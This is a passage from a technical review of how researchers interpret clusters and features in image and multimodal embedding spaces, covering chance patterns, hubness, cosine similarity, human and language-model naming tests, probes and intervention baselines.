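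Stains are also visible properties of a slide that a person could learn to recognise. Slides that cluster by stain are therefore evidence that networks learn recognisable features, but they are evidence against a claim that the model groups slides by cancer type. Grouping by features other than cancer type can lead to misclassification. de Jong and colleagues looked at cases in which a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type. In more than 95% of them, the closest neighbour responsible for the error came from the same centre as the patch, compared with the 20% expected if the centre made no difference.

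## Whether people recognise the same concept in a cluster

If neither modality nor source explains a cluster of photographs in the embedding space, someone still has to look at its members and decide what they have in common. Researchers usually do this informally, by browsing the clusters, choosing a few convincing ones to print in a figure, and naming them after seeing the members. Choosing and naming clusters this way makes the printed ones look more meaningful than the rest.

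### How many good-looking groups chance provides

Random sets can look patterned too. Both annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found a pattern in 14% of the random sets they saw. At that rate, someone who inspects 50 random sets can expect 50 × 0.14 = 7 of them to show a pattern. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1-0.86^{50}\approx 0.9995$$

Seven good-looking sets are enough to fill a figure.

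The 14% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 4 of 29 sets. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 32%. Even at 4%, 50 random sets would include two with a pattern on average, and at least one 87% of the time. For a researcher working alone, 14% is probably too low, because it counts only the sets in which both annotators saw a pattern. The average annotator found one in about a third of the random sets, which would give 16 out of 50.

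The patterns annotators found in random sets were weaker, though, covering five of the ten sentences on average, compared with about seven for the sentences that most activated a neuron. Three matching sentences were enough to count as a pattern. A caption that names a cluster should therefore include how many of its members fit the name. Chance patterns may be more or less common in photographs than in sentences. Researchers can measure how often they occur by mixing random sets from their own data with the real clusters and judging all of them without knowing which is which.

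### Points that appear in too many neighbourhoods

Some papers show a point's nearest neighbours instead of a whole cluster. If we list the 15 nearest neighbours of every photograph in a collection, each photograph appears on 15 lists on average. In high-dimensional spaces, however, a few points tend to appear on very many lists and a large number appear on none, which is called hubness. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) describes how hubness arises and finds it in embedding spaces that researchers commonly use to evaluate image generators.

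The effect is easiest to see with vectors of 512 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Any two are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between them is close to the sum of their squared lengths. The average squared length is 512, so the squared distance between a typical pair is about 1,024. A somewhat shorter vector, with a squared length of 448, has a squared distance of only about 960 from a typical vector. Because all the distances are so similar, this small difference puts the shorter vector on many nearest-neighbour lists.

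A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser, so points in dense regions can become hubs, which appear on many other points' nearest-neighbour lists. A larger sample doesn't fix this. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, but Salvy and colleagues note that scaling real vectors to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, does not remove hubs.

Dual encoders have the same problem. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counts how often each image is among the 15 that CLIP places nearest to a text query in a test set, and finds that the counts are extremely uneven. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) reports that several systems for finding videos from a description return a few videos extremely often and others never.

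Hubs can make a gallery of neighbourhoods misleading because they may appear next to many different dishes without having much in common with any of them. The photographs that appear on no list are also missing from every neighbourhood, so readers can't tell whether they would fit the names.

Counting how often each point appears on other points' nearest-neighbour lists reveals the hubs. A common correction divides the distance between two points by √(μ₁μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are their average distances to their own near neighbours. Suppose a photograph with μ = 1 is 0.9 from a hub with μ = 0.6 and 1.0 from another photograph with μ = 1. The corrected distance to the hub is 0.9/√0.6 = 1.16, while the distance to the other photograph stays at 1.0, so the other photograph is now nearer. Salvy and colleagues compared corrections on 17 combinations of datasets and embeddings and found that applying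 this one several times reduced hubness the most.

### Neighbours under a different measure

Neighbours also depend on how the researcher measures similarity. Most papers use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results in some simple recommendation models. These models use the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector to predict whether the user will like the item.

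A model might represent a user as (2, 1) and two films as (1, 1) and (1, -1). The dot products are 3 and 1, so the model recommends the first film. The films' vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first number in every film's vector by 3, and dividing the first number in every user's vector by 3, moves the films to (3, 1) and (3, -1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.8. If the films' first numbers are instead divided by 3 and the user's is multiplied by 3, the films' cosine similarity is -0.8.

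All three versions make the same predictions, so the data don't determine whether the two films are similar. Steck and colleagues prove that one common training objective allows models with identical predictions to have different cosine similarities. In an extreme case, every item can have a similarity of 0 to every other item. Another common objective, which penalises large user and item vectors separately, gives unique cosine similarities, although they may not be the most meaningful ones.

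The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but do not test this. One remedy they propose is to train on cosine similarity, as CLIP does. But CLIP's standard loss never compares two images directly, so training shapes the similarities between images only indirectly. For text encoders, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of when cosine similarity is reliable.

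Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank neighbours identically when all vectors have length 1, so switching between them tests nothing. The rankings can differ for other vectors, such as averages over a fusion model's tokens. If a photograph's neighbours are all soups under one measure and mostly salads under the other, the name "soup" depends on the choice of measure, which the researcher needs to justify.

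### Choosing clusters and names before looking

The simplest way to guard against selection bias is to choose the clusters at random before looking at any of them, and to report the result for every one. If people recognise a concept in 16 of 20 randomly chosen clusters, that is far more than the three or so expected from a 14% chance rate.

The result also depends on which members of a cluster people see. Wulff and colleagues, for example, named each of the robot model's clusters from the five samples nearest its centre. The ten most central photographs in a cluster might all be soups, while its edge contains stews, curries and cups of coffee. Sampling members at several distances from the centre would reveal this variety.

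Researchers can also choose the names in advance. In his bachelor's thesis, *Zero-Shot Scatterplot Annotation* (2026), Rupp describes a program in which users type the concepts they expect to find. CLIP turns each name into a vector, and UMAP adds it to an existing plot of images. Rupp tested the program on 2,000 small photographs from 100 classes. On average, a class's name landed 0.61 units from the centre of its images, about as close as a typical image of that class (0.65). The centres of two different classes were 3.90 units apart on average.

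But some names landed far from their images. "Baby" was 4.09 units away and "sea" was 6.45. "Socks" had no matching class, yet it landed only 0.15 from the centre of the porcupines. The program gives every name a position, even if no image fits it. Rupp measured only positions in the plot, so it is unclear whether CLIP or UMAP caused the misses. Comparing each name's vector with the image vectors in the embedding space would help show which did, and a set of unrelated names could be a baseline.

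### Recognising new members of a cluster

A person can learn what unites a group of photographs without being able to name it. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) based a test on this. Participants saw ten random images from a cluster and two new images, one from the cluster and one from outside it. They chose which new image fitted better with the ten, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

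The clusters came from two models, SeLa and MoCo, trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. SeLa sorts images into clusters during training. MoCo only learns vectors, so Laina and colleagues grouped the vectors into clusters with k-means. Each model had 3,000 clusters. Both models process only images and date from around 2020, so the percentages may not hold for current multimodal models.

Laina and colleagues grouped the clusters by purity, which measures how closely a cluster matches a single ImageNet class:

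$$\text{purity}=1-\frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

where H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster. If all the images share a label, purity is 1. An even split between two labels gives 0.90, and an even spread over 90 labels gives about 0.35. For each model, Laina and colleagues sampled ten clusters from each of seven purity ranges. They created 20 tests per cluster, and three people answered each test.

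The outside image was either random or from the other cluster with the closest average vector. The table shows how often people chose correctly.

| Purity | SeLa, random image | SeLa, similar cluster | MoCo, random image | MoCo, similar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
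| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 64.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 64.3% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

People were very good at telling a cluster's images from random ones, except for the least pure clusters. This is good evidence that most of these clusters contain something people can recognise, especially since the researchers didn't pick the best-looking ones. The result also holds for clusters that match no single ImageNet class, such as a cluster of babies, which ImageNet has no label for. The most common label in that cluster was "bassinet".

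Accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% when the comparison images came from a similar cluster. If people either knew the answer or guessed, an accuracy of 65% would mean they knew it in only 30% of the tests.

#### What the gap means for a name

Laina and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the number of clusters. There are three times as many clusters as ImageNet classes, so a single concept is often spread over several clusters, and the "wrong" image may show the same thing as the right one. They warn that the harder test alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a cluster is coherent.

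Comparing a cluster with the one most similar to it is still a useful test of its name. Suppose someone calls a cluster "snow leopards", and the most similar cluster also contains snow leopards. The name is true of every member but doesn't explain why the model separated the two groups. It would be more accurate to call the cluster one of several groups of snow leopards. In this case, people could see a difference, because one cluster had close-up portraits and the other showed the whole body. Two volleyball clusters were likewise split into indoor and beach games.

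Participants can also pass the easier test by recognising a much broader concept than the one in the caption. If Zeng and colleagues had tested their square-plate cluster against random photographs, participants could have chosen correctly just by looking for food. Testing whether they noticed that the plates were square would require comparison photographs of similar food on round plates.

The harder test lacks a baseline. Laina and colleagues found that people were right 99.0% of the time when tested on 20 ImageNet classes against random images, but do not report how people did when the outside image came from a similar class. If people often confuse two breeds of dog that ImageNet separates, a low score for two neighbouring clusters is weaker evidence against the model.

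### Replacing the examples with a description

In a second version of the test, Laina and colleagues replaced the ten example images with a short description of the cluster. The outside images again appear to have been random. With descriptions written by people, accuracy was between 94.3% and 99.0% in all but the lowest purity range, where it was 84.2% for SeLa and 78.3% for MoCo. Accuracy was 95.6% for the ImageNet classes, with the class name as the description.

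For the least pure SeLa clusters, people did better with a description (84.2%) than with ten images (71.8%). Some of these clusters contained blurry or grainy photographs, and a phrase such as "low quality photo" conveys this faster than the photographs do. A cluster can therefore be easy to describe without corresponding to any object.

Laina and colleagues also generated descriptions automatically. A captioning model described each image, and for each cluster they kept the caption closest to the others in that cluster and furthest from those of other clusters. For clusters above the lowest purity range, people using these captions were right 90.7% to 98.7% of the time, nearly as often as with human descriptions.

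Many captions did not distinguish one cluster from another, though. The 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions. "Dogs playing in the grass" described 21 of them, and "biological species perched on a branch" described 27. The captions also tended to describe objects rather than visual properties. The images in one cluster seemed to share the texture of felt, and those in another a black circle, but the captions described a tennis ball and a cup of coffee.

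Laina and colleagues also tested the captions on new photographs. They entered each SeLa cluster's caption into an image search engine and ran ten of the results through SeLa. In 91.2% of comparisons, SeLa gave a photograph found with the cluster's own caption a higher probability of belonging there than one found with another cluster's caption. But it assigned only 7.9% of the photographs to the cluster whose caption was used to find them. For the clusters used in the human tests, the figure was 12.6% with automatic captions and 18.4% with human descriptions. These figures are far above the 0.03% expected from assigning photographs at random to 3,000 clusters, but SeLa still assigned most of the photographs to other clusters.

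### Agreement on the names of single features

People may also agree on a name that is wrong. In *MultiViz*, Liang and colleagues asked 15 people to name features of the fusion model LXMERT, where each feature is a single number in the layer before the output. They split the participants into three groups of five, gave each group a different level of evidence, and asked everyone to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

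| Evidence shown | Agreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of one input that activate the feature | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| Also other inputs that activate it most strongly | 0.60 | 3.67 |
| Also highlights on those other inputs | 0.69 | 4.50 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing more inputs, but the highlights also helped rule out alternative names. For example, if three photographs show people playing sports outdoors, a highlight on the equipment suggests "sports equipment" rather than "outdoor ground".

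Liang and colleagues had no correct names to compare with, and they say they used agreement and confidence as proxies for accuracy. Everyone in a group saw the same evidence, so the same unrepresentative examples could have misled all of them. For example, five people who saw the top sentences for BERT's neuron 221 from only one source would probably agree confidently on a name that the other sources contradict. The researchers could have measured accuracy by asking people to predict from the names which new inputs activate each feature.

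In one case, other evidence did support a name. Of the five features most active when LXMERT made mistakes, people linked two to questions about colour. LXMERT was right on only 5.5% of the questions where either its answer or the correct answer was blue. The researchers then found a programming error that had swapped the red and blue channels of the images.

These results also concern single features rather than clusters. Inputs with a high value for one feature may differ in all the others and be far apart in the embedding space. A model could have features that are easy to name and clusters that are not, or the reverse.

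### Finding the intruder

An intruder test measures whether a group is coherent without asking anyone to name it. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Participants see a topic's five most probable words and one intruder in random order, and try to pick out the intruder. Most people quickly pick out "apple" from a list that also contains dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the five words have nothing in common, people tend to guess, and are right about one time in six.

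The intruder word has a low probability in the topic being tested but a high probability in another. Without the second condition, people might reject it just because it is rare. A cluster test needs similar care, since people could easily spot an intruder photograph that is much darker or sharper than the others, whatever it shows.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that was generally best at predicting the words of unseen documents did worst on the intruder test. A model that does well at its own task therefore won't necessarily produce groups that make sense to people. Chang and colleagues suggest that this model's topics were related to one another, so an intruder could come from a topic close to the one being tested. That would be the same difficulty people had with neighbouring clusters from SeLa and MoCo.

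*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds a test for that difficulty, in which people judge whether a set of words mixes two topics. In an equivalent test for clusters, people would judge whether a mix of photographs from two neighbouring clusters forms one group or two.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the intruder test to a small language model. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The test for each feature used four text excerpts that activate it and one, the intruder, that doesn't. They did the human version of the test themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One feature in seven scored below 30%.

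Their accuracy was 78% for the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly, so tests that use only the strongest examples give an inflated score. In a variation, four of the five excerpts activated the feature strongly and one activated it weakly. A language model identified the weak one 51% of the time, which suggests that a name based on the strongest examples may not describe the weaker ones. Members at the edge of a cluster should be checked in a similar way.

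#### Passing for a simple reason

A group can pass an intruder test because of a simple shared property. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines features of a model that predicts protein structure. A language model judge found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, while a rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found it in 36.3%. Of the 17 features that passed the test with the language model, 16 also passed with the rule.

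The features share a real property of the input, but recognising it requires no knowledge of protein structure. The same could happen with photographs that share a background colour or captions that share a word. Running a simple rule on the same trials, such as choosing the photograph with the most unusual average colour, would show how much of the score that rule can explain.

### Names written and tested by language models

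Human judges are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models both to propose names and to test them. In *C²R* (2026), one language model describes a feature from 15 examples. A second, GPT-5-mini, is given only the description and predicts whether the feature will be active on each of 15 new examples. Vague or mistaken descriptions lead to wrong predictions, so this tests whether the description is informative.

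GPT-5-mini matched human judges 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. A high match rate can be uninformative if most examples don't fit the description. If people accepted only 5% of examples, a judge that always answered no would match people 95% of the time. The correlation is the better guide here, and it indicates good but imperfect agreement.

Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, tested the approach on groups of Wikipedia articles and groups of summaries of US bills. They formed the groups with two topic models and with BERTopic, which clusters text embeddings. They chose eight of each method's 50 groups per collection, picking the first at random and matching the others to it by topic. At least four people reviewed each group.

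Each person read seven documents and 15 keywords from a group, then named the group. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well seven other documents fitted that name. These documents came from different levels of the group's ranking and included one that barely belonged. Language models did the same tasks.

People agreed less when rating the BERTopic clusters (0.57 for Wikipedia and 0.32 for the bills) than when rating groups built from Wikipedia's own categories (0.80). The high agreement on the category groups suggests that people understood the task and that the clusters caused the lower scores. For one sports cluster, the names included "Professional Basketball and Baseball Players" and "Sports champions". Both are reasonable, but an article about an Olympic swimmer fits only the second.

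Hoyle and colleagues also checked whether the documents people rated highest were the ones the method ranked highest. For several BERTopic clusters, the correlation was negative. People had named these clusters, but the documents they rated as fitting best tended to be ones the method ranked as less typical.

#### How well the scores match human judgement

Hoyle and colleagues compared language models with people by estimating the probability that a model's ratings were at least as close to the other annotators' ratings as those of a randomly chosen person. The probability was between 0.52 and 0.67 for five of the six models, so any of these five could reasonably replace one human rater. For the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.22 on Wikipedia and 0.30 on the bills.

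Language models were less reliable at judging which groups were better. When Hoyle and colleagues ranked the groups by how well the ratings matched the method's own ranking of documents, the correlations between language-model and human results were almost all below 0.5. This is partly because people also disagreed with each other, with a corresponding correlation between one person and the rest of 0.41 for Wikipedia and 0.09 for the bills. A small difference between two models' automatic scores is therefore weak evidence that one has more recognisable clusters.

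In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human scores across 56 features. The scores of two people who both judged a smaller set had a correlation of 0.87. People generally scored higher than the language model. This is reassuring because a model that found patterns people can't see would make the features look more recognisable than they are.

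Hoyle and colleagues point out that a language model replaces only one human judge, while disagreement between several people is itself a sign of a poor cluster. These comparisons with human judges all used text, so a model that names clusters of photographs needs its own comparison with people. The new examples should include difficult ones from neighbouring clusters. Otherwise, a name as broad as "food" could score highly for a cluster that a paper presents as evidence of a concept of soup.

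## Whether the model uses the concept

People can agree on what unites a cluster even if the model never uses it, because later layers may ignore part of the vector.

Suppose a model represents each food photograph by two numbers, one for the dish and one for the shape of the plate, and the second number varies much more than the first. A plot would show one cluster of square plates and one of round plates. If the next layer uses only the first number, swapping the plates would not change the model's answers, even though the clusters are real and people can name them.

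In CLIP, the choice between the labels "soup" and "pie" depends only on

$$v\cdot(t_{\text{soup}}-t_{\text{pie}})$$

where v is the image vector and the two t are the text vectors. A direction at right angles to the difference between the text vectors has no effect on this choice, however clearly it divides the photographs. It may matter for other labels, so a claim that CLIP uses a concept has to name the task. The synthetic scenes with coloured shapes are a real example. Both of CLIP's vectors encoded which colour belonged to which shape, but the similarity between them barely reflected it.

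Some work infers that a model uses a concept from embedding similarity alone. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, had a language model write 4,229 short descriptions for ImageNet's classes, such as "a long snout". They take the descriptions nearest to the name of the class CLIP chose and treat them as explaining the choice. This step uses only text vectors, so every photograph that CLIP assigns to a given breed of dog gets the same descriptions, even if the photograph doesn't show the snout. They also match descriptions to regions of the image, but again by similarity. To show that the snout affected CLIP's choice, they would have to change the snout and check whether the choice changed.

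### Three claims and their tests

"The model uses the concept" can mean three things, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | Predicted result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read out of the vector | Train a small classifier on the vectors | It recognises the concept in new inputs | Random labels, an untrained network |
| The output depends on the concept | Remove the concept from the input or the vector | Answers that involve the concept change and others don't | A random change of equal size |
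| Changing the concept changes the output as predicted | Add the concept to other inputs | The output shifts towards that concept | A random addition of equal size |

### Reading a concept out of a vector

Researchers call a small classifier like this a probe. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A more flexible probe may memorise the answers, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the vectors.

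To measure how much a probe can learn by memorising words, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "love" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

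| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest network gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so its extra accuracy is not evidence that ELMo encodes more grammatical information than the linear probe found. Dropout, the usual way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

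Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe guess the tag. When they replaced ELMo's layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, the probe still reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. High selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the layers above the word vectors learned anything, so a comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

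*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects to control tasks, because real words change their part of speech with context and the random tags never change. A model that only memorises is therefore best for the control task, but not for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper considers whether the vectors themselves contain what the control task requires, in which case success on random tags reflects both the probe and the vectors. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends control tasks.

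The control needs some adjustment for clusters of photographs. Most photographs occur only once, so if each had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs and could mislead the probe, such as the website a photograph came from.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a design that would carry over here. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. At the layers the paper concentrates on, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than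 on the shuffled ones. The average advantage was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

Replacing "position" with "website" in the second control would test whether a probe can distinguish soups from other dishes within one website. But even a perfect result would support only the first claim, since a probe could also detect plate shape perfectly even though the model ignores it.

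### Changing the input or the vector

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a concept is to edit the input so that only the concept changes. To test "square plate", a researcher replaces the square plate in a photograph with a round one, keeps the food, and compares the model's outputs. Edits tend to leave traces, such as sharp edges or odd lighting, so the researcher also replaces the original plate with a different square one to measure how much the traces affect the output.

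Editing the vector avoids visible traces. Let u be the direction from the average of all other vectors to the average of the cluster, scaled to length 1. There are three common edits:

- **Removing the direction** replaces v with v - (v · u)u, so that all inputs become equal along u.
- **Removing the cluster offset** subtracts the difference between the two averages from the cluster's members. This moves the cluster's centre onto that of the other points but keeps the differences between members.
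- **Adding the direction** replaces v with v + αu for inputs outside the cluster, where α sets the strength.

The researcher should write down the predictions before editing the vector. If a model uses the square-plate direction to answer questions about plates, removing it should make answers about the plate's shape less accurate without affecting answers about the food. Adding it should make the model describe round plates as square. If answers about the food also become less accurate, the edit may simply have damaged the vector.

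If nothing changes, the model may not use the concept, or it may encode the same information along other directions. Training a new probe on the edited vectors helps tell these apart by showing whether the information is still there.

A random-direction baseline must change each vector by the same amount as removing the cluster's direction does. In 512 dimensions, a vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√512 = 0.044 along a random direction, while a cluster's members might have a component of 0.4 along the direction that points towards the cluster. Removing that direction changes those vectors about nine times as much as removing a random one, so it could do more damage even if the concept were irrelevant. A fair comparison moves each vector by 0.4 in a random direction. A stricter baseline moves each vector by the same distance along the difference between the averages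 of two other clusters, because real inputs vary along that direction.

By this standard, the square-plate experiment with Stable Diffusion is a promising start. A fuller test would count how often square plates appear across a few hundred prompts, repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, and subtract the original vector when the prompt asks for a square plate.

### Groupings that led to a confirmed finding

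The best argument for plots of groups is that some have led people to faults in a model that they could then confirm.

#### A watermark and a strip of sky

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a deep network with an older design, the Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

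For each photograph, the researchers traced the classifier's score back to the pixels and divided it among them, producing a heatmap of the regions that contributed most. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks the heatmaps to 20 by 20 cells, links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and runs spectral clustering. They used t-SNE only to display the clusters.

The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles. The other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, centred on a watermark in a lower corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this watermark. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal it, because it covered very few pixels.

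The researchers had already found the watermark by inspecting heatmaps one at a time, so the clusters recovered a known fault. Editing images confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier used the watermark. The classifier stopped recognising a horse in one photograph when the watermark was removed, and labelled a sports car as a horse when the watermark was added. Removing the watermark barely affected the deep network. These edits are individual examples, but across the test photographs the Fisher vector classifier also found horses considerably more often when the watermark was present.

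To make photographs square, the researchers had repeated the pixels at the border, which gave many aeroplane photographs plain blue strips at the top and bottom. Clustering the deep network's heatmaps revealed a small group centred on those strips, which manual inspection had missed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made the photographs square in five other ways. All five lowered the average aeroplane score, and strips of random noise lowered it most. Sky-blue strips lowered it less than strips of random colours. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score, and plain strips had more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides. Changing the same pixels in several ways shows that plain, sky-coloured strips matter, not just any change at the border. The tests also show that the network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself.

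This success doesn't transfer directly to embedding clusters. The researchers calculated the heatmaps from the classifier's output, so the heatmaps should mostly exclude information that the classifier ignores. An embedding cluster can reflect any information in the vector, whether or not the classifier uses it.

Both classifiers found horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but the deep network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, not the hurdle. Photographs with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which may be easier to recognise. Someone who found a cluster of hurdles in the deep network's embeddings could easily have concluded that the network used hurdles to recognise horses. Editing out the hurdles would test whether it did more directly than the heatmaps do.

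Other kinds of model can have a similar fault. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a network to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the network's heatmaps also highlighted the watermark, along with bars, grids and fences.

#### Noodles and a baseball

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses a million ImageNet photographs and InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It records the network's activity at one random patch of each photograph as a vector, arranges the vectors with UMAP, lays a grid over the plot and averages the vectors in each cell. For each cell, an optimiser then generates an image that produces activity similar to the average, and a separate calculation estimates which classes the cell supports. The atlas has regions that look like fur, water, text or fruit.

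Because the cells are defined on the plot, one cell can average vectors that are not neighbours in the embedding space. The paper also warns that a path across the atlas that seems to lead from few fruits to many is smooth only in the projection, and that its course through the original space is unknown.

An atlas comparing woks with frying pans suggested that the classifier treats noodles as evidence for "wok". OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the classifier 45% of the time, and that some other human-designed edits succeeded up to 93% of the time. In another example, adding a picture of a baseball changed the classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

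The edits tested an impression from the picture by measuring an effect that doesn't depend on whether UMAP placed the noodles correctly. But any object in the corner might disturb the classifier, so the 45% needs to be compared with the result for unrelated patches of the same size. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies atlases to pathology models. A useful edit there would change the stain but not the tissue, because differences between hospitals can dominate such embeddings.

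#### Swapped colours in LXMERT

The third case began with single features instead of clusters. Liang and colleagues inspected five features in LXMERT, and two seemed related to colour. Questions involving blue accounted for 8.8% of the model's errors.

The features pointed to a problem with colour but could not show whether the model had learned colours badly or received the wrong ones. The researchers read the code and traced the problem to a widely used public library, where the software that prepared images for LXMERT's image encoder swapped the colour channels.

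LXMERT's accuracy of 5.5% on the questions involving blue needs a baseline as well. These questions include every one that LXMERT wrongly answered with "blue", which lowers the accuracy by construction. Green is a natural comparison, because swapping red and blue leaves pure green unchanged. Restoring the channel order and asking the same questions again would test whether the bug caused the errors. If it did, accuracy should rise sharply for blue and much less for green.

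### Sparse features in place of clusters

Clustering puts each input in one group, but a photograph can show both a soup and a square plate. Partly for this reason, researchers studying vision-language models have recently looked for directions that can combine, most often using sparse autoencoders.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained them on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. If the rows of A are the embeddings, training looks for

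$$A\approx ZD$$

where each row of D is a feature's direction and each row of Z says how strongly each feature is active for one input. Most entries of Z must be zero.

One study repeated its training with different random seeds, paired the most similar features from two runs, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. The average was 0.16 for all 4,096 features but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which accounted for 99% of the total activity. A rare feature that looks striking in a figure might therefore not appear in a second run.

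#### Features for one modality or both

Papadimitriou and colleagues give each feature a modality score, which is its average activity on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and on texts. The score ranges from 0, when only texts activate the feature, to 1, when only images do. Nearly all the most active features score close to 0 or 1, yet many of their directions barely separate images from texts.

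They attribute this to the rule that keeps only the strongest features for each input, which works roughly like a threshold. Suppose a direction gives texts values spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.40 and images values spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.35. A guess at the modality based on this value would be right at most 58% of the time. But a feature that is active only above 0.35 responds to a sixth of the texts and no images, so its modality score is 0.

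If an image feature and a text feature are active on matching image-caption pairs and have similar directions, that suggests they share content. But common features can be active together by chance. Two features that are each active on half of their inputs would both be active on a quarter of randomly matched pairs. Shuffling the captions would measure how often the two features coincide by chance.

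Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, call most CLIP features cross-modal. This doesn't directly conflict with the opposite result above, because they use different cutoffs. They compute the share of each feature's activity that comes from images, and count the feature as cross-modal if that share is within one standard deviation of the average. If the shares followed a normal distribution, 68% of features would qualify whatever the average was, even if images activated all of them far more than texts did. Their finding that most features are cross-modal is therefore largely a consequence of the definition.

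#### Claims with an intervention behind them

The stability and modality scores measure how consistently training finds the features and what they encode, but they don't show that CLIP's outputs depend on them. Yan and colleagues went further by setting groups of features to zero and measuring how well the remaining features identified a person as a man or a woman. The table shows the average probability of the original label.

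| Input | Nothing removed | Image features removed | Text features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Texts | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.639 | 0.699 |

Removing image features lowered the probability for photographs by 0.049, but removing random features also lowered it by 0.019. Without the random comparison, the effect of the image features would have looked larger. A stricter comparison would use random features that are as active as the image features, because removing rarely active features changes little.

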